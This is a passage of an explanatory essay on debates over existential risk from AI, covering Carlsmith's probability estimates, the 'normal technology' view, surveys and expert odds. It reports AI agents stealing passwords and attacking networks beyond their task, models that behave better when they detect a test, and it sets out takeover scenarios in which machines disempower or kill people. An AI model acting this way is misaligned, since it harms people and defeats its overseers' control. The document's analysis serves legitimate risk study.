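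Thompson then makes the machine too strong to punish. If several such machines compete for what people produce, people can move away from the greediest one, so each has a reason to take less. If there is only one machine, it still gains from keeping people productive. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year, and that the machine can take everything once, after which production ends, or take 40 units every year. Let δ again be the value of a unit next year compared with a unit now. Taking 40 a year is better if

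40 / (1 − δ) > 100,

which is true when δ is above 0.6. Even if the machine has no lasting interest in humanity, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so that it has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted.

The argument assumes that the machine wants what people produce. If it could use robots to make 150 units a year on the same land, a patient machine would have even more reason than a short-sighted one to remove the people. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because, although horses could still pull ploughs, their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Even if people survived by giving the machine 40 percent of their output, they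 would already have lost control because they couldn't refuse.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people can keep control of AI without halting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that people don't have to let those abilities turn into power.

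They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern people would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors because of modern tools and knowledge, not better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so the contest is between AI acting alone and people who use AI.

They also expect organisations to give machines power slowly. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before letting it run anything important. Engineers can limit what a machine does without approving its every action. They can give it access only to what its task requires, watch for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. Many of these defences work equally well against criminals who use AI and against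 AI that misbehaves on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that poorly controlled AI usually hurts a company's business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did better than its rivals. Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close, partly because of poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to penalize carelessness where the market doesn't.

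In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that this view holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He doubts that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence, since many limits lie outside the laboratory. New medicines need years of trials, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Reorganising factories around electricity took about 40 years. His team also found that the reliability of leading models had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he expects the great changes to take decades.

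### Replies to the "normal technology" view

Some critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for machines that could eventually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" did not mean "mundane or predictable". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

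The essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a version of the same reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes both predictions. The one about forecasting now looks doubtful, given AI's results in the Metaculus Cup. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders hardly tested the one about self-interest, because the volunteers risked at most a pound.

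People who use AI will stay ahead of AI alone only if they add something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than follow the machine. Suppose an AI makes the right choice in 95 of 100 cases, and its supervisor overrules it in ten, correcting four mistakes but changing six right choices to wrong ones. Together they get 93 right. A company in that position would save money and make fewer mistakes by removing the supervisor. The pressure to remove supervisors will grow if more fields become like chess.

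Gradual testing works well on a clumsy machine but less well on one that behaves better when it detects signs of a test. In July 2026, agents also reached real computers during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look for it by examining a machine's internal workings and using other AIs. They may be right, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests engineers have not solved the problem yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and fear of rivals make slow, careful adoption least likely.

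The two sides disagree less about the danger of gradually handing control to AI. Narayanan says that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. He thinks laws and politics can prevent it, but many of his critics doubt that governments will act in time.

### From disempowerment to extinction

People could lose control of their future without dying out, as chimpanzees have. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might even be prosperous. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" only for extinction. Two people who give different odds of an existential catastrophe may therefore mean different events.

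Predicting extinction takes a further argument, because people live in so many places and circumstances. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could stop the disaster, survive it or adapt. If a machine caused the disaster, part of the explanation might be that the machine kept going until nobody was left.

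It might do so without intending to kill anyone. People wiped out the Yangtze river dolphin, or very nearly, with fishing gear, ships and dams that they had built for other purposes. The Argument's reviewer gives examples of what a superintelligence might do, such as using up the oxygen in the air or producing too much heat. The danger from heat is easy to estimate. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of energy. The average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15 °C), rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat the planet has to shed. If machines used 600 times as much energy as people do now, from a source such as nuclear fusion, they would add a tenth to that heat. The warming would be about

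288 × (1.1^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 7 °C.

If energy use rose to 6,000 times its present level, the waste heat would raise Earth's average temperature above 50 °C, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors. At 2 percent growth a year, reaching that level would take more than 400 years. If machines built more machines so fast that energy use doubled every year, it would take about 13 years. Extinction from waste heat therefore requires an enormous industry that people have no power to stop.

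Competition for resources could have the same result. The Xerces blue butterfly died out in the 1940s after San Francisco spread over the dunes where it lived. A machine might take farmland for solar panels, or metals that people use. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could work throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving people their planet. Even slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so. A machine with no such concern would probably start with the Earth's resources, because they are the closest.

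A machine might also kill people because they threaten it. Tasmania's government paid hunters to kill thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. People could threaten a machine by switching it off or by building a rival to it. But they would threaten it less as it grew stronger, and it could take away their chips and weapons instead of killing them. A machine would have the strongest motive to kill people if it could defeat them now but thought it might lose to them later.

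## How likely the whole argument is, and why experts disagree

In 2021 Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be true. He split it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
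| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

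The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 2 percent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got about 1 percent and 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

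### Updating the premises for 2026

Most of what happened in 2026 bears on the first two premises. AI systems proved theorems that had defeated experts, broke into a well-secured simulated company network and out-argued champion debaters, and companies are competing to sell agents that plan. Someone who now treats both premises as certain, and leaves the other four alone, gets

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

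The July incidents are evidence about the third premise, that it is hard to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents stole passwords that nobody had told them to steal, which suggests it is hard. But newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident, although they may have noticed they were being tested. Raising the probability of this premise from 40 to 60 percent brings the total to 15 percent, and lowering it to 20 percent brings the total back to 5 percent.

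The premise about $1 trillion of damage has gained less support. Carlsmith compares that sum to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the July attacks caused no damage on that scale. He expected smaller failures to come first and thought people might respond to them in time. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some tests while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). No event in 2026 directly tested the last two premises.

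But it may be a mistake to keep the same probabilities for the later premises. Carlsmith put the third as low as 40 percent partly because engineers had 50 years to make progress. If the machines arrive decades before 2070, engineers will have had less time to make them safe.

### How a chain of premises can mislead

Estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make it look too small. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and if they never give a single step more than 90 percent, the total can't exceed about 53 percent for six steps or 35 percent for ten. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

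People also find it hard to imagine that they have really learned that the earlier premises are true. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that four things must go wrong for a catastrophe. If AI is hard to control, each goes wrong with a probability of 80 percent, and if it is easy, 20 percent. Each step considered separately has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying four of those gives about 6 percent. The correct answer is

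0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21.

One failure would be a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the next failure more likely.

A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which no machine seeks power, such as people using AI to dominate others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route he omits, in which many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken economies and governments until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

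A chain of premises can make a risk look too large if it leaves out steps. For instance, Thorstad distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it far enough to disempower everyone, two steps that a single premise can combine. Carlsmith restated his argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check on his estimate, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also doubts his own picture because such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it too.

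### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

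Each of these possibilities faces a difficulty. AI progress so far shows little sign of hitting a barrier. A ban would require every country to give up something valuable. Machines and people may compete for resources. More powerful machines also need more reliable safeguards.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The table shows how the overall chance of destruction depends on each one's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed.

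| Outlook | Barrier | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Trusts mainly in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Trusts mainly in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5 percent. To keep the risk at 5 percent, someone who thinks a barrier or a ban has an 80 percent chance of working must also be 75 percent confident that safe goals or oversight would prevent destruction if neither works.

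The calculation assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, a reversal that *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) presents as refreshing. But the calculation then counts any way of surviving that is not on the list as destruction. Adding a fifth way to survive with a 50% chance of working would halve every total in the table. Carlsmith's method has the opposite bias, because he leaves out some of the ways to fail.

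The two calculations also cover different periods. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they point this out to critics when defending the claim that conflict with machines could end in destruction. If safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1 percent over a decade and 95 percent over 3,000 years. A person could therefore accept their conclusion and still expect to live out a normal life.

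### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Such estimates mostly interested specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In posts that more than 100 million people saw, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

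Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He was giving his own view, not the company's, and later added that the risk from today's models is low (Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

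Coxon's posts revealed little about specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but feared what the pressure to win would do later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and perhaps to pause making their models more capable.

### Odds of different events

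News reports often list people's odds side by side as if they were all for the same event. Axios, for example, gives Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI causes human extinction. But in a 2025 interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave the same range for machines taking over, which people might survive, and called it a "wild guess".

Tegmark gave CBS News his odds in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other people's odds, including those of Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

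| Speaker | Event | Period and conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | None given | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Tegmark, September 2026 | People lose control of AI | A few decades, with an unrestricted race to build billions of superintelligent robots | "Way above 50%" |
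| Williams, September 2026 | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |

Williams's 70 percent applies only if nobody slows AI down, so his overall estimate would be lower once the chance of a slowdown is included. If he thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall figure would be 40 percent. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so the risk over a longer period would be higher. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade, for example, would come to 41 percent over fifty years.

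Sceptics seldom give a probability. LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. In 2024 Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In September 2026 she questioned how soon the danger could arise, telling CBS News that AI systems were nowhere near people's general abilities.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving such numbers at all. When the head of alignment research at an AI company says "10 percent", most people assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about how people hear the number. Carlsmith argues for giving numbers anyway, because a phrase such as "significant risk" is even vaguer and numbers help people find out where they disagree.

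### What surveys have found

A large survey avoids relying on the views of a few famous people, but the one researchers still used for comparison in November 2026 dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take part, and 2,778 responded. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high answers pulled up the mean. The question combined two outcomes and set no deadline.

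In a related result, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if somebody builds AI able to beat humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this result in arguing for a halt.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for a larger survey by another team. The organisers tried to reduce the resulting bias, but some may remain. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part because he thought the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

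Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a slightly reworded version of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so their forecasts may be less accurate for a question about 2100.

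Newer surveys often cover a different outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but most people could still survive.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answers are far from independent, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, including published estimates of the risk.

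Surveys can show that many people who work on AI take the danger seriously. They are much weaker evidence of how great the danger is, because the people surveyed have no experience of similar events to check their judgement against.

### Which premises divide people

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of the disagreement. They used several language models to break each guest's arguments into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired conclusions from opposite sides, 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on human relationships.

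The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, and they mostly shared values on existential risk. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single fault.

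Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the language models had to infer premises that the guests left unstated. But the result is consistent with Carlsmith's list of premises. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks it would be fine for machines to disempower humanity against its will, so few dispute his last premise. People disagree about when the machines will arrive, how hard they will be to align, and whether a failure would spread beyond repair.

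Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, helps explain why evidence had not settled those questions. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified rewards, but examples of systems learning the wrong goal from a correct reward were few and open to interpretation. She found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking but no public example of it in a real AI system. Several of the six researchers she interviewed, all of whom worked on existential risk, said they relied more on theory than on experiments. Someone who distrusts theory about machines that don't exist yet could therefore see little to fear in the same evidence.

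The attack on Hugging Face has since provided a public example of power-seeking, but the two sides still disagree, perhaps partly because their initial estimates were so different. Suppose everyone agrees that such an attack is three times as likely if AI will eventually prove uncontrollable as if it won't. Someone who had put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 50 percent should then raise it to 75 percent, while someone who had put it at 1 percent should raise it only to about 3 percent.

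### Charges about motive

Many people responded to Coxon and Hubinger's warnings by asking what the two stood to gain. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a company valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some critics saw the warnings as advertising that its product was powerful enough to end the world. Newport treated the warnings as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

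The accusation that these warnings are advertising is weak in Coxon's case. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and asked for limits that would cost AI companies money. The accusation is harder to dismiss for people who still work at the companies, though saying that their employer has no plan for controlling its product would be an unusual way to promote it.

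Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social effects of AI, and a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* have complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The editorial also argued that such talk attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings had caused the investment boom. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Politicians have limited time, so one problem can crowd out another, but that is only a reason to divide attention sensibly.

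Companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. Nick Clegg, who urged people to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones, was Meta's president of global affairs. Meta was spending billions of dollars on AI and had much to lose from strict regulation. But Mitchell, a professor at a research institute, is also sceptical, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to criticise the industry freely.

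A speaker's motive affects how far to trust their word. If a company would warn of danger whether or not the danger were real, its warning is not evidence and should not change what listeners believe. The same is true of reassurance from a company that would offer it in any case. Motive therefore matters much more for Coxon's claim that executives are more afraid in private than in public, which outsiders have to take on trust, than for an argument that anyone can check, such as Carlsmith's.
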